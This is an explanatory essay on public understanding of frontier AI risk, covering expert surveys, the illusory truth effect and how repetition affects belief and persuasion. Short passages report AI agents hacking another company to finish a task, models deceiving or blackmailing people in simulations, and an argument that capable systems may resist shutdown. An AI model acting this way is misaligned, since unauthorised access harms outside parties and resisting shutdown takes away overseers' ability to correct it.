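# Public Understanding of Frontier AI Risk and the Effects of Repeated Exposure

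## What it means to understand AI risk, as opposed to having heard of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which in 2026 are the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers, company employees and journalists have warned for some years that these systems or their successors could do catastrophic harm. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Many people have since heard such warnings repeatedly, and research on public understanding examines what they have understood from them.

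Pollsters can easily find out whether people have heard a warning, but it is harder to find out whether they understand it. Someone can hear a claim twenty times, worry about it and support a law because of it, and still be unable to say what it means.

### The risks the public hears about

Misuse is the simplest risk to explain. People use an AI system to do harm, for example by designing a virus, breaking into a network, or flooding an election with faked video. The system needs no aims of its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They placed the combined risk of weapons and cyberattacks among the five likely to do the most severe harm in the next five years, along with false information,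 dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and the centralization of power.

Loss of control is a different worry, in which an AI system pursues a goal in a way its makers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains to newcomers that AI programs follow goals set by humans but may take dangerous or illegal steps on the way. It gives the example of some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Specialists also make a theoretical argument, which they call instrumental convergence, that very different goals favour the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. A capable system might therefore resist being switched off without any malice.

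Extinction is an outcome that either misuse or loss of control might in principle cause. Researchers often ask about it together with a permanent, severe loss of human control, and the term existential risk from AI covers both. This part of the debate reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very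 near term".

By November the warnings had become even more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. The article also reports that expecting a government's overthrow by the following May remains an outlier's view, that even the most worried community mostly expects such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and that many premises of the argument are hotly contested. A reader who remembers the quotation but forgets these qualifications has heard of the risk without understanding it.

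### Six things a person can have or lack

Dana is a hypothetical school bookkeeper. One morning in September 2026, she hears on the radio that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. She sees the same claim in a headline that evening, and a colleague repeats it at lunch the next day. Each contact with the claim is an exposure, and the number of exposures is the dose, so Dana's dose is three.

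Dana has awareness, since she has heard of the risk. (A stricter pollster would ask her to name risks from AI without showing her a list, and she might not name this one.) She also has familiarity, the sense of having met a claim before, whether or not she can explain it. She lacks comprehension, the ability to say correctly what a claim or policy means and what would follow from it. Dana thinks scientists worked out the 10% by testing chatbots like the one on her phone. The figure came from Hubinger, who, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, gave it as his personal view about future systems. He later said that the risk from today's models remains low.

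When a pollster asks Dana how worried she is about AI, she says "very". This is her level of concern. When asked to name the most important problems facing the country, she mentions rents and hospital waiting times but not AI, so AI has low salience for her, meaning she ranks it low against other issues. She also says yes when asked whether the government should license companies that build frontier AI. This is support, which means favouring a policy when asked about it. She could not say what a licence would require a company to do, and quite possibly she had no view on licensing until the pollster asked.

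Specialists show some of the same gaps. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In another survey, about half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10% or more. The samples and methods differ, but the results need not conflict, because a researcher can think a disaster far too likely and still name another problem as their main concern.

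Understanding AI risk also does not necessarily make people worry about it. An engineer who can explain instrumental convergence correctly but rejects it understands the argument better than Dana does and worries less. Using concern to measure understanding would wrongly rank Dana above him.

Surveys often blur these distinctions, partly because the easy way to measure knowledge is to ask people how much they have. Field's survey of 111 AI experts used a five-step scale for technical terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The bottom of that scale is a reasonable measure of awareness, but the top measures confidence, because respondents never have to define the term. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) separates what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do, and finds that the vast majority of survey questions on AI concern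 what people think. However, that category includes evaluations as well as knowledge. For example, it includes questions on whether AI will be good for society, which can't be marked right or wrong.

### What "accurate" can mean when experts disagree

A person understands AI risk accurately if they comprehend it and their beliefs match the known facts and the real spread of expert opinion. The expert-opinion requirement seems awkward to apply to extinction risk, because experts disagree so widely about it.

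The newest large survey of AI researchers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the median respondent said 10%, and the mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*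 that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, while another quarter ranged from 25% to 100%.

In the previous round, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the general question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares these results with its own survey. Between the two rounds, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. A journalist could therefore cite the same two surveys to report that researchers' fear of AI had doubled or that it had barely changed.

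These figures have weaknesses. Nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not answer. The sample probably includes too few researchers at the frontier companies, since their employers publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts used to draw up its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. Wording can matter a great deal too. The researchers' middle estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, it was 2098. Portfolio reports that the authors cannot fully explain the gap. The extinction estimates seem steadier, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that several differently worded questions drew similar answers.

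Press coverage removes most of this detail. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article on the 2023 round, recalls that the headlines all said roughly that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They presented the median answer as the researchers' shared view and left out the part of the question about disempowerment.

Hanania overstates the disagreement behind these numbers when he tells non-experts that the field "can't agree on anything". In the same 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. But he is right that no one could mark Dana's own estimate of the chance of extinction right or wrong, whether she says 1% or 40%. A researcher who wants to know how accurate her understanding is has to test four other things.

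Facts about current systems are the obvious place to start, though they go out of date quickly and a single news story can mislead readers about them. Financial Express describes experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people in simulated settings, and cautions that these do not show today's systems escaping into the real world. That caution is fair for those experiments, but a reader who generalized from it would be wrong, given what the Los Angeles Times reported about the 700 agents. Other facts are ones the public cannot check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. A fair test could therefore ask people what METR concluded, but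 could hardly ask them whether the conclusion is right.

A person can also know the spread of expert opinion without agreeing with the experts. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI was about 50%, ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. The attendees were asked for their own view, so they may still have known what researchers think. Testing knowledge of the spread requires a direct question, such as what share of AI researchers in a given survey put the risk at 10% or more. "Nearly all" and "only a handful" would both be wrong answers.

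Answers about what is in a policy are easier to mark, because they can be checked against its text. A law's text sets out which companies it covers, what they must do and by when. Whether the law is wise is a separate question that experts' risk estimates do not settle. In 2024, AI Impacts asked its respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

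The most demanding test is to have someone restate an argument and the main objection to it. For loss of control, a good answer would be roughly that a system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running, so a capable one may resist shutdown. The main objection is that future AIs may be tools with no drives of their own, and people can turn a tool off. Both positions have serious defenders. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, while 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. The test's advantage is that people can pass without choosing a side. Its drawback is that somebody has to read the answers and grade them by a consistent standard.

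### Two expectations about repeated exposure

According to one view in research on science communication, called the deficit model, Dana should understand AI risk better if she keeps hearing about it for another year. On this view, people hold mistaken or indifferent attitudes because they lack information. Giving them information moves their beliefs towards those of experts, and suitable concern and support follow.

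The rival account is that repeated exposure mostly makes people familiar with a claim. Dana remembers the claim but forgets its source and the conditions under which it holds. It may even seem truer to her just because she has heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. More exposure then increases awareness, and perhaps concern and support, but leaves comprehension about the same. Both accounts predict that more people will say they have heard of the risk, so a poll that measures only awareness cannot distinguish between them.

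Field makes a deficit-model argument about experts. In his sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. He concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with clear conceptual foundations. The correlation gives this advice little support, though the advice may be sound. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who apply to such a programme are probably already worried and read the literature for that reason. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts, so the same reasoning would imply that teaching them engineering would reduce their concern.

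Dreksler and colleagues report that members of the public who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. This weakens the simple version of the deficit model, in which knowledge pushes everyone's attitude the same way, but it does not refute the model as a whole.

Another reason to doubt that repetition teaches is that the message often changes slightly when it is repeated. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, while Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to about 2036. According to the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' article, safety researchers at Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade" at more than 10%, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Other estimates circulating that month came with conditions that are easy to drop. *Will AI kill us all---or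 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them: Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date in the statement cited, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

The 10% figure can also mislead, because it appears in estimates of different events. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that all humans will die within a decade. The median in the AI Impacts survey is also 10%, but for extinction or disempowerment, and the general question sets no deadline. In the Delphi study, experts judged 18 of their 24 risks to have a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, where catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Someone who meets all three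 figures may well feel that each confirms the others. Estimates are much higher when the bar is lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, was 70%.

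### Discrimination and response bias

Researchers can distinguish learning from mere familiarity by using two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Participants read a mix of true and false statements and accept or reject each one. For example, they might see the true statement that Hubinger gave his estimate as a personal view and the false statement that Anthropic officially puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

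Two quantities come out of the answers. Discrimination is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. Response bias is a general readiness to call statements true, whatever their truth. The formulas are

d-prime = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true statements accepted) + z(share of false statements accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If someone accepts true and false statements equally often, d-prime is 0, which means they cannot tell the two apart. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "true", and a positive c means they lean towards "false".

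Suppose a group takes such a test, follows AI news for a month, and takes it again with comparable statements. The numbers here are invented, and the last row is an alternative result for the second test.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the month of news | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After, if people accept more of everything | 75% | 55% | 0.55 | −0.40 |
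| After, if people have learned | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

For the first row, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25, so their difference is 0.51 (calculated before rounding the z values) and their sum is zero. In the second row, the z values are 0.67 and 0.13. Their difference is only slightly larger, at 0.55, but half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.40. The group has become more willing to answer "true" but is barely better at telling true statements from false ones. In the last row, people accept as many true statements as in the second but reject three quarters of the false ones, and d-prime more than doubles.

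A quiz made up only of true statements would show a gain of 15 points whether the group had learned or merely come to accept more of everything, and a campaign could report either as a success. On a quiz with equal numbers of true and false statements, the group would score 60% before the month and 75% after it if it had learned, but 60% both times if it had merely come to accept more of everything. In the second case, a change in c would show that people had become more credulous, which the unchanged score would not. One would expect that change if contact breeds familiarity and little else.

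Results from two tests are comparable only when their statements are about equally hard, because almost anyone will reject absurd false statements, and d-prime will then be high. The method also needs statements whose truth somebody can establish, which rules out "AI will cause human extinction" but allows "About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more", along with a false version that says nearly all of them did.

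## Experiments on repetition with other subjects

Nearly all experiments on repetition have used topics other than AI. Psychologists began with nonsense words and trivia and moved on to advertising claims and news headlines, while political scientists have sent people articles about climate change and other public issues over several weeks. In these experiments, unlike in a poll, researchers randomly assign people to see a claim once, nine times or never. If the groups later differ by more than chance would allow, the number of exposures caused the difference.

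### Why a repeated statement seems truer

In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that people come to like an unfamiliar, neutral thing more after repeated exposure to it, even if they learn nothing about it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which liking rose up to about 62 exposures and then declined.

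The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a claim more after repeated exposure, which is different from liking a thing more. Hasher and colleagues reported it in 1977. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts that they asked people to judge true and false statements, such as the false one that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the same people judged a mixture of old and new statements and rated the old ones as more valid, whether they were true or false. In most later experiments, participants similarly read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate them along with new ones. The researcher swaps the lists between participants, so that each statement is old for some people and new for others. This keeps differences in plausibility from being mistaken for an effect of repetition.

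The usual explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily the mind handles something. A statement takes less effort to read the second time. People notice the ease but not where it came from, and they take it as a sign of truth because claims that are easy to process are often true in everyday life. If this is right, other sources of ease should also make statements seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people did judge statements in a readable font to be truer than the same kind of statement in a less readable one, without any repetition.

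According to a newer account, the referential theory, repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between its ideas, so they seem to belong together. Many people had no particular reason to connect "artificial intelligence" and "extinction", and on this account every headline that puts them in one sentence strengthens the link. The two explanations are compatible, because well-linked ideas are also easier to process.

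### The second hearing and the tenth

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, far fewer than a person who follows the news will hear. Hassan and Barber used more repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 American adults used their own computers or phones to view 50 obscure trivia statements (for example, that the gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days) for four seconds at a time. Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order, and participants rated how interesting they found it. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment had 57 participants aged 18 to 35, and statements appeared one, nine, 18 or 27 times.

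| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Mean truth rating, experiment 2 | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic. If *k* counts how many times a person has met the statement, including the moment of rating it, the curve is

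truth rating = a + b × ln(k)

where a is the rating of a new statement and b sets how steeply belief rises. The second hearing adds b × ln(2/1), or 0.69b. The tenth adds b × ln(10/9), or 0.11b. So on this curve the second hearing does between six and seven times as much as the tenth, whatever the value of b. Another way to put it is that belief rises by the same amount each time the number of hearings doubles, so going from ten hearings to twenty does no more than going from one to two.

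The measured averages are even more lopsided than that. In the first experiment, the second hearing added 0.51 points, and the next eight together added 0.42, or about 0.05 each. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.62 and 0.52, and 18 further showings added 0.09, which is indistinguishable from chance.

These experiments don't firmly establish the exact shape of the curve. For each participant, Hassan and Barber correlated the truth ratings with the number of showings and then with its logarithm. The average correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52 in the first experiment and from 0.47 to 0.56 in the second. The logarithm fit better than a straight line, but another curve that climbs quickly and flattens might fit as well. A logarithm also never stops rising, whereas these data look more or less flat after nine showings. The samples were small, and many people who signed up dropped out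 before the second session.

Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly so that nobody would leave with false beliefs. This is a larger limitation for anyone interested in learning, because a quiz without false statements cannot distinguish learning from a greater readiness to say "true".

If the curve applied to Dana's three exposures to the 10% claim, the evening headline did more to make the claim seem true than her colleague did at lunch, and a year of further headlines would add fairly little to that effect.

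### How large the effect is, and what weakens it

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth rating of a repeated statement is higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

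The estimate includes a correction for missing studies. Small studies with unimpressive results tend to go unpublished, and the pattern of published results suggested that this had happened here. The uncorrected average, which Ye, Attali and colleagues give in *Supplementary Information*, was 0.57, so the correction removed about a third of the effect and left one that is small but hard to dismiss.

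Several comparisons in the meta-analysis are relevant to news about AI. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant once Ye and colleagues had allowed for other features of the studies. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response bias, with little sign of better discrimination. Paraphrases raised belief at least as much as exact repetition did (0.63 against 0.36), though the difference was again not significant and there were only 16 results for paraphrases. This matters because two articles about AI risk rarely use the same sentence. The effect was much weaker for news headlines than for trivia (0.17 against 0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers did not always choose ambiguous headlines, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more skeptical.

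What people do when they first encounter a statement seems to matter more than anything they do later. When participants merely read the statements, the effect was 0.47. When they had to judge each statement's truth as they read it, the effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same contrast with claims about invented products. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 product claims, did sums for about a minute, and then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer. In the second experiment, participants judged each claim's truth at first reading and later rated new and repeated claims as equally true. The results were the same whether 20% or 60% of the claims carried a bright red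 "Advertising" label, so people evidently did not discount familiarity more when they saw more advertisements.

Judging accuracy at first reading removes the effect only temporarily, though. Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to disappear after about two days. Someone who hears a claim about AI on the radio and considers whether it is true may, a few days later, be no better protected than someone who didn't.

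Attaching doubts to a claim may also protect against the effect of repetition. When experimenters introduced a statement with words such as "it is unlikely that", repetition had an average effect of 0.01. When participants learned after the reading phase that certain statements were false, the effect reversed to −0.90, which means they found those statements less credible than new ones. Tagging a statement "false" or "disputed" while people read it did not reliably help. These figures are rough because Ye and colleagues had only five to ten results for each comparison. The result for hedging phrases still matters, because headlines about AI tend to omit the conditions on an estimate.

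### Whether knowledge or conviction protects people

Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. They proposed that people rely on fluency first and consult what they know only if a statement does not already feel right.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has reopened the argument over that model. The dispute is partly about what counts as having knowledge, since people can remember a fact without using it when they judge a statement. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Brashier and colleagues that is consistent with this. Participants who checked statements for accuracy as they read them showed a smaller effect, at least when they had the knowledge they needed. Plausibly, knowledge protects people who stop to use it,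 and most people don't do so when reading the news.

Strong opinions might protect people against the effect of repetition better than knowledge does, because people argue against claims they dislike. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this with Americans who accept the science of climate change. In two experiments, participants saw claims for eight seconds each, some that sounded like a climate scientist and some that sounded like a climate sceptic. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated old and new claims from 1 to 6.

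Participants believed the scientist-like claims more than the sceptical ones, but seeing a claim once before raised the ratings of both kinds. In the second experiment, with 110 people who accept climate science, the average rating rose from 3.18 to 3.78 for sceptical claims and from 3.70 to 4.56 for scientist-like claims. The first experiment, with 47 such people, showed a similar pattern. The two increases did not differ statistically significantly in either experiment. Even the most worried participants, classed as "Alarmed" by a standard questionnaire, rated the sceptical claims at 3.50 if they had seen them once before and 2.97 if they had not.

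Participants' attitudes evidently gave little protection against the effect of repetition, though this was tested only over a quarter of an hour and with a list that mixed claims that fit their views with claims that didn't. The study is also less informative about accuracy than its title might suggest. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were correct and half of the scientist-like claims were wrong, so believing a sceptical claim was not always an error. The findings imply that repetition should make "AI could kill everyone" seem a little truer to someone who thinks the idea is silly, and "AI is just a tool" a little truer to someone who fears AI.

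### Messages on public issues, followed for weeks

Campaigners want to know whether opinion on an issue changes and whether the change lasts. A truth rating after 15 minutes is of little use for this, so researchers need panels, which question the same people several times.

A single message often has little lasting effect. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* reports an example from de Vreese, who showed people news about the enlargement of the European Union. Those who saw a story about politicians' strategies were 0.44 points more cynical, on a five-point scale, than those who saw one about the issues. A week later the difference had fallen to 0.02 points.

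*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a five-wave panel study of 2,588 participants that tested whether repetition helps. Some participants received one persuasive message about climate change, and others received three, spaced either two days or a week apart. The researchers followed them for up to ten weeks after the first message. One week after treatment, durability was 32% for one message and 83% for three. However, three messages did not persuade people more than one did. Eight weeks after treatment, the advantage in durability was gone, and only 6% to 8% of people in either group remained persuaded.

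If durability means the share of the original shift that survives, a message loses 68% of its effect in a week. If each new message also simply adds its own shift to whatever is left, three messages a week apart should leave people, just after the third, 1 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 1.42 times as persuaded as one message does. With two days between messages, the figure would be about 2.2. The panel showed no such build-up. The later messages seem to have restored the opinion that the first one produced, without pushing it any further. The rate of decay was not constant either. If 68% of what remained had vanished every week, about 0.01% of the shift would have been left after eight weeks, but 6% to 8% was left, so apparently most people return to their earlier opinion quickly and a few do not.

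The missing build-up should be treated with some caution, because a difference between one dose and two is hard to detect. Political scientists gave Americans partisan news articles about legalising marijuana, a week apart, and found no reliable sign that two articles moved opinion further than one. However, their estimate was so imprecise that it ruled out almost nothing. They calculated that detecting a difference would take more than 12,000 people, even in a simplified experiment where the second article worked as well as the first. The climate panel was much smaller, although its messages may have been stronger.

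The same political scientists had more success measuring decay. People who watched one clip in favour of breaking up big technology companies wanted, on average, to break up 0.49 more companies than people who had watched a cooking clip. A week later, the difference was 0.23. The effect decayed much more slowly than in de Vreese's study, which is a reason not to quote a single half-life for persuasion.

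Repeated exposure did add to the effect in one experiment, described in Communication Currents, in which people read news articles that all presented an issue in the same way. After two weeks, the opinions of those who had read several articles had shifted further than those of people who had read one. The effect of reading several articles was still present four weeks after the last one, while the effect of a single article had disappeared by the sixth week. People with moderate knowledge of politics shifted the most. Researchers usually explain such patterns by saying that people who know little don't take the message in and people who know a lot have their own arguments ready. This is plausible, but it is an easy explanation to come up with after seeing the results.

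These panels all measured attitudes. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, measured the accuracy of beliefs, which comes closer to understanding. Over four waves, the last with 2,898 participants, they randomly assigned Americans to read coverage of climate science, opinion articles that cast doubt on it, or stories about the political fight over climate change. In slides for the National Academies, Porter explains that they also varied how many articles people read.

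Reading about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate and made them more inclined to think that government should act. Stories about partisan conflict had no measurable effect. According to The Independent's *Scientific coverage of climate crisis can change minds, but only fleetingly*, the gains had largely disappeared by the later waves of the study, and sceptical opinion articles reversed them. Wood told the newspaper that what people learned "faded very quickly".

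These results count against both the deficit model and the rival account, that exposure produces only familiarity. People did learn from the articles, but the learning did not last, and a contrary article could undo it. Contrary articles are normal in coverage of AI risk, where a warning and a rebuttal often appear on the same day.

### Fatigue and reactance

Repetition can also annoy people. Researchers distinguish between message fatigue, which is weariness from too many similar messages, and reactance, which is the urge to push back when feeling pressured to think or do something. Fatigued listeners stop paying attention, whereas those who feel reactance may pay close attention and become more opposed to what the message urges.

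Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback that shows how reactance can work against the illusory truth effect. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them and made them trust him less, which lowered their belief. Trivia statements in a laboratory don't arouse this suspicion, because nobody gains from convincing participants that they are true.

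In everyday campaigns, annoyance may build more slowly than expected. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, showed people advertisements against distracted driving for nearly two weeks, varied how many they saw each day, and collected 1,416 observations, several from each person. Compared with people who saw unrelated messages, those who saw the campaign thought harder about it and showed more reactance, but did not differ in fatigue or attitudes. The study also tested whether these responses changed over time, either in a straight line or along a curve. Only anger did, increasing steadily with each exposure.

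That study covered only two weeks, and most people already agree that texting while driving is dangerous, so it does not rule out message fatigue. Longer studies are harder to interpret. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026) surveyed 601 American adults about vaccine messages and reached 305 of them again. In the second survey, people who had seen more messages were more tired of them, but more exposure in the first survey predicted less fatigue in the second. A single survey could have shown only the first of these patterns. The second may have arisen because people who were already tired of the messages avoided them, or because the half who dropped out were the tired ones.

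In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song showed 845 people repeated messages about limiting climate change. In their account, whether fluency or fatigue explains the response depends on how sympathetic the audience already was to the message. If so, the same warning about AI, repeated the same number of times, may affect different audiences differently.

### Whether familiarity brings support

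In the 2000s, most people had heard little about nanotechnology and a few had heard a lot, roughly as with AI risk a few years ago. In polls, people who said they were familiar with nanotechnology tended to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers concluded that support would grow as the public became more familiar with it.

Kahan and colleagues tested this hypothesis, that familiarity breeds support, in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). They gave one group of Americans a short, balanced account of the possible benefits and risks and gave another group no such account. The informed group was not more favourable on average, but its members divided according to their values. People who favoured individual freedom and respected established authority became more positive about nanotechnology, while people who favoured equality and collective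 responsibility became more worried.

The experiment also suggests that familiarity and support were correlated in the polls because people who already like technology read about it. Field's finding that worried AI experts know more safety concepts has the same weakness, since experts who were already worried may have read more about safety.

Kahan and colleagues gave people information only once, so they tested the effect of information rather than repetition, and nanotechnology never became a daily news story. Their result still gives reason to doubt that exposure to AI risk will move the whole public in one direction. Two groups can move apart while the average stays the same, and a poll that reports only the average won't show the split.

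### Rereading and recalling

Students have the same trouble as the readers in these experiments. A student who reads a chapter for the fourth time finds it easy and concludes that she knows it. It is easy because she has seen the words before, but in an exam she has to produce the content without them.

Roediger and Karpicke tested the difference in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). Some students studied a short prose passage in four consecutive periods. Others studied it in one period and spent the next three trying to write down what they remembered, with no feedback. After five minutes, the study-only group recalled 83% of the ideas and the recall group 71%. After a week, the study-only group recalled 40% and the recall group 61%, although the study-only group had read the passage about 14 times and the recall group about three times. The study-only group had also been the most confident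 that they would remember it.

Recall practice works partly because it is harder. A person recalling an idea without the text has to rebuild the connections between its parts, and each success makes the next one more likely. Failure also helps by showing her what she is missing. Spacing the attempts over days makes each one harder still, and psychologists have repeatedly found that spaced practice produces longer-lasting memory than the same amount of practice in one sitting. Headlines are well spaced, but they require no recall, so Dana can recognize "10% chance" every time without remembering who made the estimate or what it refers to.

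Spacing out repetitions is not enough on its own. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which spaced repetitions produced a larger illusory truth effect than repetitions close together. An interval that helps a student who tests herself could also make an unchecked claim more convincing to someone who only hears it again.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* offers some evidence closer to public communication. It examined inoculation, in which people read a warning about a misleading argument before they meet it. Participants saw a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming, either immediately, about ten days or about 30 days after the warning. Some of those in the 30-day group received the warning again on the tenth day, as a booster. Participants estimated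 what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This tests knowledge of expert opinion, and the same measure would work for AI risk. As the title indicates, boosters aimed at memory strengthened resistance over time. But this booster repeated the original message, so the experiment cannot show whether making people recall the message would have worked better than showing it again.

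### What carries over to AI risk

The shape of the dose curve, which shows how perceived truth changes with the number of repetitions, is probably the most transferable result. Studies have found it with both trivia and rumours, and the proposed mechanism does not depend on the subject. The finding that true and false claims gain about equally should also apply to AI risk, since a claim's fluency does not depend on whether it is correct. If so, repeated coverage would make both "a leading researcher puts the risk above 10%" and "scientists have measured the risk at 10%" seem truer, and do little to help readers tell them apart.

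Experiments with AI risk information are a better guide to the size of the effect than trivia experiments, which use statements that participants can't judge and don't care about. Claims about extinction are upsetting, and many people will find them either obvious or absurd. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements, although Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it increased belief even in the claim that the earth is a perfect square. A forecast about AI resembles an opinion or an advertising claim more than it resembles trivia, but only 12 of the 366 results in the meta-analysis came from opinion-like or advertising claims.

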